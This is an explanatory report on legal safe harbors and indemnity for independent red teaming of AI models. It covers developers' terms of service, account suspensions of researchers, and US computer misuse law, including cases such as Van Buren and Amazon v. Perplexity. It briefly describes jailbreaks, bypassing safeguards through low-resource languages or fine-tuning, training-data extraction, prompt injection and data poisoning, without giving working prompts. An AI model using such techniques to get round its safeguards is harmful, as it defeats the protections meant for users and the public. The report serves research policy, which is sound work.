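# Legal Indemnity and Safe Harbor for Independent Research on AI Models

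## What is independent AI testing, and what would legal protection for it consist of?

In independent testing of artificial intelligence (AI), people who do not work for an AI system's developer examine the system after its release. Much of this work is red teaming, a computer security term for acting as an attacker. For example, a tester tries to make a chatbot explain how to build a weapon or repeat private data from its training material, and then reports the weakness. This often breaks the developer's terms of service, the contract users accept to use the system, because those terms forbid many of the outputs a tester has to provoke. Depending on the method and the country, the tester may also break laws on computer misuse, copyright or illegal content.

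*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) asked the large AI companies to remove part of that risk by committing to a legal safe harbor, under which a company would take no legal action over good-faith research, and a technical safe harbor, under which it would not suspend the researchers' accounts. The paper appeared in March 2024 together with an open letter. Eight of the researchers introduced both on the website of Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute, which had earlier proposed a safe harbor for research on social media. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), a Stanford HAI policy brief by six of the same researchers, put the number of signatures at over 350. According to the brief, many AI companies had pledged at the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems, but while some paid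 for reports of security holes, few gave concrete protection to people who studied anything else.

### Who tests AI systems, and what they look for

The 2024 group is a fair sample of the people who do this work. Most were computer scientists at universities such as MIT, Princeton and Stanford. Others came from nonprofit organisations, and one, Reid Southen, had helped document what he and a co-author called a "visual plagiarism problem" in the image generator Midjourney. AI Village, which runs public testing events, also brings in large numbers of volunteers.

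Independent testers look for some ordinary computer security flaws, such as a hole that lets an intruder into another customer's account, but most of the problems they look for are of other kinds. The harm often lies in what the system produces for a user who has logged in normally, such as hate speech, false statements about real people, instructions for self-harm, biased answers, or passages of training data that contain personal information. Longpre and colleagues list findings that outsiders made after models were released. Some outsiders got past a model's safeguards by writing in languages with little training data. Others found prompts that reliably defeat those safeguards (jailbreaks), or showed that a customer could remove them through the fine-tuning service that the developer sells.

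AI researchers borrowed the term "red team" from computer security, where it means a group that has the organisation's permission to attack from the outset. They also use it for testers who may have no permission, a difference that matters in law. Developers run authorised red teams, both in-house and by invitation. OpenAI, for instance, selects outside testers through an application process and commissions work from them, as little as five to ten hours a year for some, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. People on such a programme need little extra protection, but the company decides who takes part, which Longpre and colleagues see as a conflict of interest. They add that outsiders often cannot reproduce the results that companies publish about their own testing.

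### Why a tester usually needs an account

A developer that keeps its model private runs it on its own servers, so every test is a request sent from an account, often a paid one. The developer can log the request, block it or close the account. Researchers can study search engines without an account and read many social media posts without the platform's help. But chatbot conversations are visible only to the user and the company, so outside researchers have to generate their own evidence.

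Models with downloadable weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) are an exception. A researcher can run one on a private machine, where no developer can cut off access, and Longpre and colleagues give this as one reason so much red teaming had concentrated on Meta's Llama 2. This only partly solves the problem, because researchers prefer to test the systems that millions of people already use, and a deployed product contains more than a model. When a product refuses a request, the refusal may come from an input filter, the model or the interface, and an outside tester often cannot tell which.

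Researchers' dependence on their accounts also affects what they choose to study. In informal conversations collected by Longpre and colleagues, researchers said they had picked milder attacks over more dangerous ones, and text over images, because they feared the company's reaction. This is a chilling effect, meaning the loss of lawful or valuable research because people fear legal action or losing access. The conversations can't be used to measure the size of the effect because, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledge, they left out everyone whom fear had kept from starting.

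### Good-faith research

A researcher and a criminal may type the same prompt, so any legal protection needs a test that separates them. AI researchers took their test from a May 2022 policy in which the US Department of Justice directed federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main US law against unauthorised access to computers. The policy defines this research as accessing a computer solely for "good-faith testing, investigation, and/or correction of a security flaw or vulnerability". The work must be done in a way "designed to avoid any harm to individuals or the public", and the information must be used primarily to make the class of devices or services the computer belongs to, or their users, safer. The department's example of bad faith is a person who looks for vulnerabilities in order to extort the owners and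 calls it research.

The term "security flaw" is too narrow for AI. For example, a chatbot can give worse medical advice to one ethnic group without giving anyone unauthorized access to a computer. Longpre and colleagues therefore expanded the definition of protected research to include attempts to elicit "any unwanted behavior" that the developer's usage policy, its list of permitted and forbidden uses, would normally disallow. The outputs that the policy forbids to ordinary users thus become natural subjects of protected research.

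In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that runs programmes through which organisations receive and often pay for reports of flaws, announced a standard safe harbor for AI research that its customers can adopt (HackerOne, 2026). The *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement* covers testing for a "potential flaw, vulnerability, or unintended outcome". It omits the Justice Department's word "solely", which helps a researcher who has a second motive such as publication. But it is narrower in requiring that the findings serve the safety of the AI system or its users, whereas the department's wording included the whole class of similar devices and services. Neither wording mentions people who don't use the system, such as a woman whose face someone else puts into a fake nude image, although much AI safety research is about them.

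The broader definition does not bind prosecutors. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, told CyberScoop that the department's language "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" and that the company had pressed for further guidance.

### Safe harbors and disclosure policies

A legal safe harbor is a rule or promise that shields conduct from legal action if stated conditions are met. In computer security, these conditions usually appear in a vulnerability disclosure policy, which is an organisation's published rules for testing its systems and reporting flaws to it. *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026), by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and four partner agencies, lists what a policy should cover: which systems outsiders may search, which methods they may use, how they should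 report, and how long they should wait before going public. US federal civilian agencies must have such a policy, and the European Union's Cyber Resilience Act requires suppliers operating in the EU to have one.

The duties researchers accept in exchange for protection are fairly standard. CISA's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy Template*, written for federal agencies, asks researchers to report promptly, to exploit a flaw only as far as needed to confirm it, and to stop as soon as they come across sensitive data. Longpre and colleagues would apply these duties to AI, including a period of confidentiality after the report, usually 90 days.

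Some of the rules will need rewriting for AI testing. The 2026 guide says a policy may prohibit "repeatedly accessing the system". That is reasonable when the test is a break-in, because one successful entry proves it can be done. But a test for bias requires repeated access, because the researcher sends hundreds or thousands of prompts that differ only in a name or a pronoun and compares the answers.

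"Safe harbor" also has an older use in internet law. Section 230 of the US Communications Decency Act protects online platforms from many claims over what their users post, and Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) limits their liability when users upload infringing copies. A research safe harbor instead protects outside researchers from the AI developer, without changing the developer's liability for its model's outputs.

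### Five protections and two lawsuits

Legal protection for researchers can mean any of five things, and a company can grant three of them in a paragraph on its website. The first is authorisation, which is permission from a system's owner to access and test it. Authorisation defeats claims that depend on a lack of permission, such as those under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). The second is a waiver of contract terms, which suspends the clauses that forbid the test so that the researcher does not breach the contract. The third is a promise not to sue. The test may still break a contract or a statute, but the developer gives up its right to go to court over it.

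Only a legislature, not a developer, can grant statutory immunity. It bars the claims that the statute covers, no matter who brings them. The Justice Department's policy is not statutory immunity because it is internal guidance that creates no enforceable right, as TechInformed's *Cyber agencies push disclosure beyond the reporting inbox* points out.

Indemnity is a promise by one party to bear another's losses or legal costs, including those from claims by third parties. An indemnified researcher can still be sued and lose, but the party that made the promise pays. Contracts often separate a duty to defend, which covers lawyers' bills as they arrive, from a duty to reimburse the final settlement or judgment. A researcher without much money may care more about the duty to defend, because the bills start long before any judgment.

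Suppose a researcher buys an account with an image generator, bypasses its filters, and publishes a report showing that the system reproduces photographs from its training data. The developer sues for breach of its terms and for unauthorised access under the CFAA. Then a photographer whose pictures appear in the report sues for copyright infringement.

| Protection | The developer's lawsuit | The photographer's lawsuit |
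|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Answers the CFAA claim | No defence to the copyright claim; at most, evidence of good faith |
| Waiver of contract terms | Answers the contract claim | No effect: the photographer is not a party to the contract |
| Promise not to sue | Answers both claims | No effect: the promise binds only the developer |
| Statutory immunity | Answers the claims that the statute covers | Answers the claim, if the statute covers copyright |
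| Indemnity from the developer | Little use: the developer would be funding both sides | Does not stop the claim, but moves the cost to the developer |

A promise not to sue covers both of the developer's claims, but it does not make authorisation and waiver unnecessary. It doesn't stop a prosecutor from bringing charges, and Longpre and colleagues accept that a company's safe harbor covers only civil liability. Authorisation can still help indirectly, because a prosecutor will struggle to prove that access was unauthorised when the owner has publicly authorised it. And if a developer breaks its promise and sues, the researcher still has to appear in court and show that the work met the conditions.

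Only someone with the right to authorise research can do so. CISA tells agencies to leave a supplier's hosted software out of their policies unless the supplier agrees, and HackerOne notes that an adopting company cannot authorise research on other companies' AI systems. Many AI products run on another firm's model, so a bank may welcome attacks on its customer-service chatbot, but the model's supplier may still object.

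Writers on the subject often confuse these protections. In the CISA guide's sample clause, the company declares the research authorised and promises to take no legal action; if a third party sues, the company "will make this authorization known". SecureWorld wrote in *Cybersecurity Agencies Standardize Guidance for Vulnerability Disclosure* that under such provisions good-faith research "will be defended by the company". But the clause commits the company only to stating that it authorised the research, perhaps in a letter to the court, whereas a defence would mean paying for lawyers. CyberScoop mistook a disclaimer for an indemnity when it described Anthropic's terms as seeking to "indemnify" the company and quoted a passage that disclaims warranties. A disclaimer limits what a customer can claim and does not oblige anyone to cover another party's costs.

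Longpre and colleagues also use the term loosely in their March 2024 proposal. Their abstract refers to "indemnifying public interest safety research", but the commitments they drafted for companies are mainly waivers and promises not to sue, with a declaration of authorisation under the CFAA. If someone else sues the researcher, the company would only have to take steps to make the researcher's good faith known. A developer could adopt the whole text and owe nothing towards the photographer's claim.

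## What do AI developers' terms forbid, and how have they been enforced against researchers?

A developer's terms of service usually incorporate its usage policy, so a tester who breaks the policy also breaches the contract. As of late 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all forbid jailbreaking in some form. The companies differ in how researchers can get permission and in what they can do to researchers who proceed without it.

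### The clauses that catch testing

OpenAI has the most direct wording. Its *Usage policies* (2026), in the version that took effect on 20 November, forbid "unsolicited safety testing" and "circumventing our safeguards", in the same list as terrorism and weapons development. OpenAI does not define "unsolicited", but in ordinary English it covers any test that OpenAI did not ask for, including all independent red teaming. The same document allows customers to use the models for "model evaluation and benchmarking". That is consistent with the ban if benchmarking means measuring how well a model writes code, but hard to reconcile with it if a benchmark counts how often a model gives out dangerous instructions.

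The table compares OpenAI's rules with those in Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) and Midjourney's *Terms of Service* (2026). SpaceXSI is the new name of xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. The Google row also draws on the company's general terms, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks such documents.

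| Developer | Rule that catches red teaming | Permission the documents mention |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No unsolicited safety testing or circumvention of safeguards | Case-by-case exceptions for specific partners |
| Anthropic | No intentional bypassing of guardrails, for example by jailbreaking | Prior authorisation from Anthropic |
| Google | No circumvention of safety filters, jailbreaking or adversarial prompting | Google's own safety and bug testing programmes; possible exceptions on scientific or educational grounds |
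| SpaceXSI | No jailbreaking, adversarial prompting or prompt injection | A place on an official red team, or written consent |
| Midjourney | No adult content or gore, and no attempts to infringe intellectual property | None |

Google says only that it "may" make a scientific exception, so a researcher cannot rely on one in advance. Meta's terms also prohibited much of this work when Longpre and colleagues reviewed them in 2024. The licence for its Llama 2 model ended a user's rights if the model's outputs became part of an intellectual property lawsuit, although Meta could not take back a copy that a researcher had already downloaded.

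A tester can also breach the policies without bypassing anything, because each of them lists forbidden content. *Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek had in force in November 2025. All five banned illegal activity, incitement to violence, harm to children and abuse of the platform. The study concluded that research into how easily users can breach guardrails "would be prohibited despite its importance". It checked the other companies' terms against Anthropic's clauses, which were the longest set, so it measured how detailed each policy is, not how strict. Google's single line on safety filters, for example, covers as much jailbreaking as a page would.

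The same study shows that the terms also restrict research other than red teaming. OpenAI forbids classifying people by their social behaviour or personal traits, a common task in computational social science. Anthropic forbids systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek all restrict passing a chatbot off as a human, which psychologists must do to test whether people can tell the difference.

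**Automated extraction.** Bias tests involve thousands of prompts, so researchers automate them. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) forbid individual ChatGPT users to "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output". Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) forbid bots and scripts unless the user connects through the API, the paid interface through which other software sends prompts to the model. Researchers can avoid these restrictions by using the API, but their results may not hold for what ordinary users see, because the API may lack the consumer product's filters, memory and hidden instructions. Midjourney forbids automated tools altogether.

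**Reverse engineering.** OpenAI's terms forbid users from trying to discover the "underlying components" of its services, including its models. The ban could cover a researcher who works out a chatbot's hidden instructions from its answers. The terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI make an exception where the law overrides such a ban, as European law partly does for software; Midjourney's terms do not. OpenAI's November 2026 policy also forbids attempts to extract "protected reasoning" by getting around safeguards. A researcher would need that hidden reasoning to check whether it matches the explanation the model gives the user.

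Clauses against training competing models are aimed at distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another company's outputs. Anthropic bans training any AI model on its outputs without authorisation, so a researcher needs permission even to train a small filter on them to recognise harmful answers. OpenAI limits its ban to models intended as alternatives to its own, but extends it to outputs that someone collected during an evaluation and later supplied for training. Researchers often publish their transcripts so that others can check the work, and they would have to argue that publishing does not count as supplying the outputs for training.

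The broadest clause, in Anthropic's consumer terms, forbids conduct that the company reasonably believes exposes it to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms". Read literally, the clause forbids using Claude to produce an accurate report of its failures.

### From suspension to indemnity

A developer's quickest remedy is to restrict the account, which requires little proof. Anthropic may warn, slow down, suspend or cut off a user it suspects of a violation. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) let the company suspend accounts without notice, at its sole discretion, and Midjourney may ban anyone "at any time, and for any reason". Companies look for violations partly with automated tools. The help page for Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* describes a mix of automated systems and human review that looks for, among other things, attempts to get around safety protections,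 though such a system checks prompts without access to the user's motive.

A researcher whose account is terminated can lose more than access to one chatbot. SpaceXSI and Midjourney give no refund, and according to ConductAtlas, a breach of Google's terms can lead to the loss of the whole Google Account, which for many people holds their email and documents. Anthropic forbids anyone it has banned to return through another account, so a researcher who opens a second one to finish a study breaches the terms again. Suing over a wrongful ban is rarely worthwhile, because OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXSI each cap their liability to a user at the greater of $100 and the fees the user has paid. OpenAI counts only fees from the last twelve months, and Anthropic only those from the last six. The terms don't cap the user's liability to the company.

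To recover money from a researcher, a company has to bring a claim. OpenAI and Midjourney send most disputes to private arbitration, though OpenAI users can opt out within 30 days of opening an account. SpaceXSI sends disputes to courts in two Texas counties. Under Midjourney's terms, each side pays its own lawyers, even if it wins.

Most of the terms also require users to indemnify the company, the opposite of the protection that researchers have asked for. OpenAI requires this only of businesses and organisations, and only for third-party claims. Midjourney requires it of all users, also for third-party claims. Anthropic's consumer clause covers losses and lawyers' fees arising from a breach or even an "alleged breach", and is not limited to third-party claims. SpaceXSI adds a duty to defend. If an image generator reproduced a photographer's pictures in a researcher's tests, and the photographer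 sued both the researcher and the developer, the developer could try to pass its own legal costs on to the researcher.

OpenAI promises to protect its API customers against copyright claims over outputs, but its *Service terms* (2026) exclude cases where the customer "knew or should have known" of the copyright problem. A tester who sets out to extract copyrighted text will find it hard to claim not to have known.

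### What a developer would have to prove

OpenAI and Midjourney chose California law to govern their terms. To win a breach of contract claim there, the company must prove a valid contract, its own performance (or an excuse for not performing), a breach by the user, and damage caused by the breach. It can usually prove the first three without much trouble, since the user clicked to accept the terms, the service ran, and the logs contain the prompts.

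Damage is much harder to prove. The computing cost of a test is small, and the researcher has normally paid it. The company may spend staff time fixing the flaw, but the flaw existed before the test. Any large loss would come from customers leaving after they read the report, and true information about the product would have caused it. In *Food Lion v. Capital Cities/ABC* (1999), television reporters had lied to get jobs in a supermarket chain and secretly filmed how it handled food. A federal appeals court refused to compensate the chain for the effects of the broadcast, because it had not met the standard of proof for defamation, and left it with two dollars. A researcher who has accepted a company's terms can't count on the same result, because *Food Lion* was not about breach of contract. In *Cohen v. Cowles Media* (1991), the US Supreme Court held that the First Amendment did not protect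 newspapers from liability for breaking a promise of confidentiality.

One of two ways companies can get around the problem is to set damages in advance. Grok also runs inside the social network X, under X's terms, which set damages of $15,000 per million posts for large-scale scraping. CryptoRank's *How the new X terms of service gives Grok permission to use* reported that the scraping penalties were still in the 2026 version, and quoted the Knight Institute's view that X's terms "will stifle independent research". Courts enforce such sums if they are a reasonable estimate of the loss, but not if they are a punishment.

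A developer's other option is to ask for an injunction, a court order to stop, which is enough to end a research project. OpenAI exempts injunctions against "unauthorized use or abuse" from its arbitration clause, so it can go straight to court. It would have to persuade a judge that money could not repair the harm, but it would not need to put a figure on its loss.

### The researcher's defences

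A court can refuse to enforce a contract term when public policy clearly outweighs the interest in enforcing it. Judges usually look for that policy in legislation, and no US statute gives anyone a general right to red-team an AI model. Publishing the results is better protected, because the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids any clause in a standard-form contract that stops customers from publishing reviews or performance assessments. The Act might defeat Anthropic's clause on reputational harm if the company used it against a published report, but it would not excuse the jailbreak that produced the findings.

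Rules against unfair contract terms protect some researchers more than others. Under US law, a term is unconscionable if the user had no real chance to negotiate it and its content is unfairly one-sided. Users don't negotiate a chatbot's terms, but a ban on jailbreaking has an obvious legitimate purpose, so a court is less likely to strike it down than an indemnity that covers unproven allegations. In the European Union, an unnegotiated term does not bind a consumer if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance against them. SpaceXSI has already exempted European consumers from its indemnity, but it defines a consumer as someone acting wholly or mainly outside their trade, business or profession. That includes a hobbyist who tests Grok at the weekend but probably not a professor who tests it for work.

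Copyright preemption is a US defence based on Section 301 of the Copyright Act, which overrides state-law claims, including contract claims, that are in substance copyright claims. Federal appeals courts disagree about which contract claims it overrides. In *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996) the Seventh Circuit enforced a licence that restricted the use of a telephone directory on disc, but in *ML Genius v. Google* (2022) the Second Circuit rejected a website's contract claim over copied song lyrics. For AI research, the defence works best against bans on collecting and reusing outputs. OpenAI's terms give users ownership of their outputs, so OpenAI would be using a contract to control copying of material it does not claim to own. The defence does little against a ban on jailbreaking, which restricts how people use a service rather than what they copy.

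OpenAI and SpaceXSI both provide that failing to enforce a term does not waive it, so years of tolerating testing do not amount to accepting it, although researchers sometimes assume they do. SpaceXSI also excludes any statement by its employees from the agreement and asks for "official written consent" in its usage policy, so an engineer's friendly email is weak evidence of permission.

### What companies have done so far

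The only way AI developers are known to have enforced their terms against independent testers is by suspending accounts, and most of the evidence comes from the 2024 study by Longpre and colleagues. As of late 2026, no developer is publicly known to have sued an independent tester for breaching its terms.

One study reviewed the policies of seven companies: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Inflection, Midjourney and Cohere. Only OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed, at least in part, how they identified and punished violations. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for a decision, and the study found an appeals process at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. Anthropic's terms now mention appeals, as do those of SpaceXSI, which the study did not include.

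The study also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had each suspended researchers' accounts during public interest research, Midjourney most often. It withholds most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so nobody else can count the cases or check what led to them. Researchers can't tell from the suspension message whether a filter closed their account after a burst of violent prompts or a manager closed it because they had criticized the company.

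The exception is the artist Reid Southen, whose work on Midjourney is public. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his accounts without warning or explanation and gave no refunds, which cost him hundreds of dollars in subscriptions. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses, which made new accounts hard to open. Southen co-wrote the study, which doesn't include Midjourney's side, so the reasons for the bans remain uncertain.

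In its terms from that period, Midjourney warned users that if they knowingly infringed someone's intellectual property and this cost the company money, "we're going to come find You and collect that money from You". The May 2026 terms no longer include that sentence, but they keep a rule from the same period in which Midjourney threatens legal action or a permanent ban against people who "try to violate" intellectual property rights, whether or not it costs the company anything. To the company, a test of whether the model reproduces film stills looks like such an attempt.

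OpenAI made the best-known accusation against a tester after *The New York Times* sued it for copyright infringement. The newspaper's evidence included long passages of its own articles that ChatGPT had reproduced. In February 2024 OpenAI asked the court to dismiss parts of the case, and wrote that the newspaper had paid someone to hack its products. It alleged tens of thousands of attempts and deceptive prompts that broke its terms of use. OpenAI's legal arguments for dismissal concerned other matters, such as whether the newspaper had sued too late over older copying, so Longpre and colleagues overstate the accusation's role when they describe it as the basis for the request. In April 2025 Judge Sidney Stein dismissed some secondary claims and let the main copyright claims go ahead, without finding that the newspaper had hacked anything.

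The argument therefore failed to keep the newspaper's evidence out of the case. It still gives researchers some reason to worry, because OpenAI described repeated prompting through an ordinary account as hacking, and most red teamers work that way. Unlike *The New York Times*, a doctoral student could not afford to answer such an accusation.

### How strong is the evidence of a chilling effect?

The informal conversations behind Longpre and colleagues' 2024 study suggest that fear changes how researchers work as well as what they choose to test. According to the study, many wait until someone else has tested a system without being punished, then copy that person's methods. Some share sensitive findings only with close contacts, which delays disclosure and makes the work harder to reproduce. Researchers disagree about whether to warn a company before publishing and whether to release the prompts.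 Participants also had a strong impression that knowing someone at OpenAI helped applicants get into its access programmes. If so, the burden falls mostly on researchers without connections.

These reports are credible accounts of what some researchers experienced, and they are consistent with the suspensions. But everyone in the conversations had gone ahead with the research, and the study does not count how many of them described each problem. Davidson and colleagues read contracts and interviewed no one, so their work shows only that the terms could deter research. They acknowledge that their conclusions need to be checked with the researchers affected.

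However, researchers have published many jailbreaks of commercial models under their own names, even though the terms prohibited the work. In July 2026 the security company Mindgard publicised a way to make Grok produce sexual and violent images, despite SpaceXSI's ban on jailbreaking. Its founder, Peter Garraghan, told Axios (*Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images*, 2026) that more time on the jailbreak would turn up worse material that "will trigger police at your door". The limit he had in mind was criminal law, which no developer can waive.

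The terms probably shift red teaming towards safer topics, open models and people with institutional backing, rather than stopping it altogether. Nobody knows how large the shift is. Llama 2's popularity among red teamers is weak evidence for it, because some researchers would have chosen the model anyway for its downloadable weights, which allow deeper technical analysis.

A sound measure of how much the terms deter research would cover everyone able to do it, including those who don't. The sample might be everyone who has published at the main machine learning and computer security conferences in recent years, plus doctoral students. An anonymous survey could ask which projects they dropped or changed, and why. It should distinguish between fear of a lawsuit, of losing an account, and of prosecution over illegal images, since each calls for a different remedy. It should also separate these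 fears from ordinary reasons such as cost. To test whether the terms themselves deter research, the survey could describe the same project to everyone, randomly vary the terms of service, and compare how many say they would go ahead.

Changes in company policy make it possible to check how the terms affect researchers' actual behaviour. OpenAI extended its safe harbor to academic safety research in early 2024, after reading a draft of the proposal. A study could compare published tests of OpenAI's models before and after that change with tests of models whose developers had changed nothing. New releases also attract testers, so one comparison would prove little, and the study would need several policy changes at different companies. The developers hold the rest of the data, namely how many accounts they have closed whose owners said they were doing research, and how many of those they later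 restored.

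## Can testing an AI model count as computer misuse under US law?

Computer misuse is a crime as well as a ground for a lawsuit, so a tester could be prosecuted even though a developer suing for breach of contract will struggle to prove damage. A tester who only types prompts from a valid account probably doesn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), although no appeals court has decided such a case. The risk is much higher for testers who return after a ban, access another customer's data, or break into the servers behind the model.

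### What the CFAA forbids

The CFAA covers at least every computer that connects to the internet, as the US Supreme Court noted in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the leading case on the statute. Section 1030(a)(2) poses the greatest risk to testers, because it makes it an offence to obtain information by intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization" or in a way that "exceeds authorized access". A stranger who logs in with a stolen password has no authorisation, while an employee who logs in properly but then opens files that are closed to her exceeds it. A chatbot's answers are information, so a case against a tester would depend on whether the tester lacked or exceeded authorisation. Penalties range from a fine to ten years in prison.

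Section 1030(a)(5) covers damage, which the statute defines as impairment to the integrity or availability of data, programs or systems. One of its offences does not require unauthorised access. It applies to anyone who knowingly transmits "a program, information, code, or command" and so intentionally causes damage without authorisation. Sending a prompt meets the transmission requirement, but an offensive answer in the tester's own chat window is not damage. Flooding a service with prompts until it goes down for other customers would cause damage, and planting false data in a model's training material might. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) applied the offence to attacks on self-driving cars, since the car counts as a computer, and expected prosecutors to add wire fraud charges.

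A company that sues over unauthorised access must usually also prove a loss of at least $5,000 within one year, as the law firm Cooley explains in *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Courts disagree about what counts as loss. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, counted the hours that Facebook's employees spent investigating and responding. But the Supreme Court wrote in *Van Buren* that the definitions of damage and loss focus on "technological harms", such as corrupted files. In 2024 a California judge relied on that passage to rule that the social network X could not count its investigation costs, and dismissed its CFAA claim against the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had studied hate speech on X. In January 2025 a Delaware judge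 threw out a jury verdict for the airline Ryanair against Booking.com because Ryanair had not proved $5,000 of qualifying loss.

If courts follow the narrower view of loss, a developer can claim little from someone who only typed prompts, because nothing needs repair. On the Ninth Circuit's older view, a few days of a security team's time would be enough loss to sue. Prosecutors don't have to prove any loss for the basic offence of unauthorised access.

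### *Van Buren* and the gates

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, searched a police database for a licence plate in return for about $5,000. He had a valid login, but his department allowed searches only for police work. A jury convicted him of exceeding authorised access, and he received 18 months in prison. The Supreme Court reversed the conviction by six votes to three.

The dispute was over the word "so" in the rule that a person exceeds authorised access by obtaining information that he or she is "not entitled so to obtain". The government took "so" to include any limit on the circumstances in which the person may obtain the information, such as a rule against personal use. The majority took it to mean "by using a computer that the person may access". On the majority's reading, an employee who may open Folder Y but not Folder X commits an offence under the CFAA by taking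 a file from Folder X, but not by taking one from Folder Y for a bad reason. The Court called this a "gates-up-or-down" test, because a person either can or cannot enter a system, or an area within it. A tester's motive therefore doesn't affect whether access was authorised, which protects both researchers and people who jailbreak a chatbot for fun.

In footnote 8 of *Van Buren*, the Supreme Court declined to decide whether access is unauthorized only when it breaches technical limits, or also when it breaches "limits contained in contracts or policies". If breaching a contract is enough, a developer could argue that a clause such as OpenAI's ban on "unsolicited safety testing" makes testers' access unauthorized.

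The rest of the opinion makes that argument difficult. The Court warned that the government's reading would make criminals of people who embellish a dating profile or use a pseudonym on Facebook, and cited a brief on how it would affect online civil rights testing. It also objected to making criminal liability depend on how private parties word their rules, since a company can phrase the same rule as a limit on access or on use. A contract term could still work as a gate, for example by closing a set of files to a customer. A ban on safety testing is different because it lets the customer enter the service but restricts what she does there. Footnote 9 also helps testers because it links authorisation to authentication, a system's check of a user's credentials.

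### Revoked access and public pages

Power Ventures ran a website that used customers' Facebook passwords, which they had handed over, to let them manage several social networks in one place. Facebook sent the company a letter telling it to stop and blocked its internet addresses, but Power Ventures switched addresses and carried on. The Ninth Circuit held that breaking a website's terms of use is not enough to violate the CFAA. But Facebook could revoke access even though its users had consented, and Power Ventures' continued access after the letter was unauthorised (Jones Day, *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform*, 2026). A tester who continues after a ban therefore faces far more legal risk than one who only breaks the terms of use.

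In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), researchers who wanted to test hiring websites for discrimination asked a federal court in Washington, DC, to protect them from prosecution in advance. They planned to create fake profiles of employers and job seekers, which the sites' terms prohibited. The judge held that violating a consumer website's terms does not violate the CFAA, and dismissed the case because the researchers no longer had reason to fear prosecution under the statute. Their earlier fear was reasonable, because the Justice Department had testified in the case that it could prosecute a breach of terms that caused only trivial harm. The Supreme Court later cited this testimony.

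The data company hiQ Labs copied public LinkedIn profiles to predict which employees were likely to leave their jobs. LinkedIn sent hiQ a letter in 2017 telling it to stop, and hiQ went to court for permission to continue. The Ninth Circuit sided with hiQ in 2019, and again in 2022 after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider the case in light of *Van Buren*. The Ninth Circuit reasoned that a page anyone can read without logging in has no access restriction, so a letter cannot make reading it unauthorised. This helps people who test a chatbot that answers without a login, but most serious testing requires an account.

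hiQ still lost in the end. In November 2022 the trial judge ruled that it had breached LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by having contractors set up fake accounts. The following month hiQ accepted a judgment of $500,000 and a permanent injunction. It also accepted liability under the CFAA for using fake accounts to reach pages behind the login. A settlement doesn't bind other courts, but the case shows how little a victory on the CFAA is worth to a defendant who has also agreed to a contract.

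### The first AI cases

In 2026 the Ninth Circuit decided a case about an AI agent, software that carries out tasks for its user. Perplexity's browser, Comet, includes an assistant that can shop on Amazon through the user's account. Amazon won a preliminary injunction in March, which the appeals court lifted on 4 August. The assistant sends screenshots from the user's computer to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions, so Perplexity never contacts Amazon's servers directly. The court concluded that the user, rather than Perplexity, accessed Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. Power Ventures, by contrast, had used its own systems to send messages through Facebook.

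Because the judges worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability, they also relied on the rule of lenity, according to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026). Under that rule, courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The judges found Amazon's evidence of irreparable harm weak, which matters to testers because a developer could also seek an injunction under the CFAA. EleutherAI, a nonprofit that researches language models, had joined the Electronic Frontier Foundation's *Brief of Amici Curiae* (2026) supporting Perplexity. In September the court rejected Amazon's attempt to restore the ban, Wendy Davis reported in MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

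The decision helps people who build testing tools more than people who use them. A university group that publishes a browser extension for testing chatbots can now argue that the volunteers who install it, not the group, access the developer's servers. But the court noted that Amazon could still regulate its users through its terms of service. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman asked whether Amazon could now bring CFAA claims against those users. The court also limited its ruling to the facts before it, so a company that controls its agent more closely, or whose servers contact the website directly, might get a different result.

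No court has issued a final decision on whether a prompt can violate the CFAA. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which runs an AI search engine for doctors, sued a competitor, Pathway Medical. Its *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* alleged that prompt injection (input written to override a model's instructions) violated the CFAA and that the defendants had used someone else's credentials. In June, OpenEvidence sued another competitor, Doximity, accusing its executives of impersonating physicians and using malicious inputs to extract OpenEvidence's code. To register with OpenEvidence, users had to enter a ten-digit number that the US government issues to healthcare providers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Medical AI Firm Says Competitor Hacked Prompts to Steal Secrets*.

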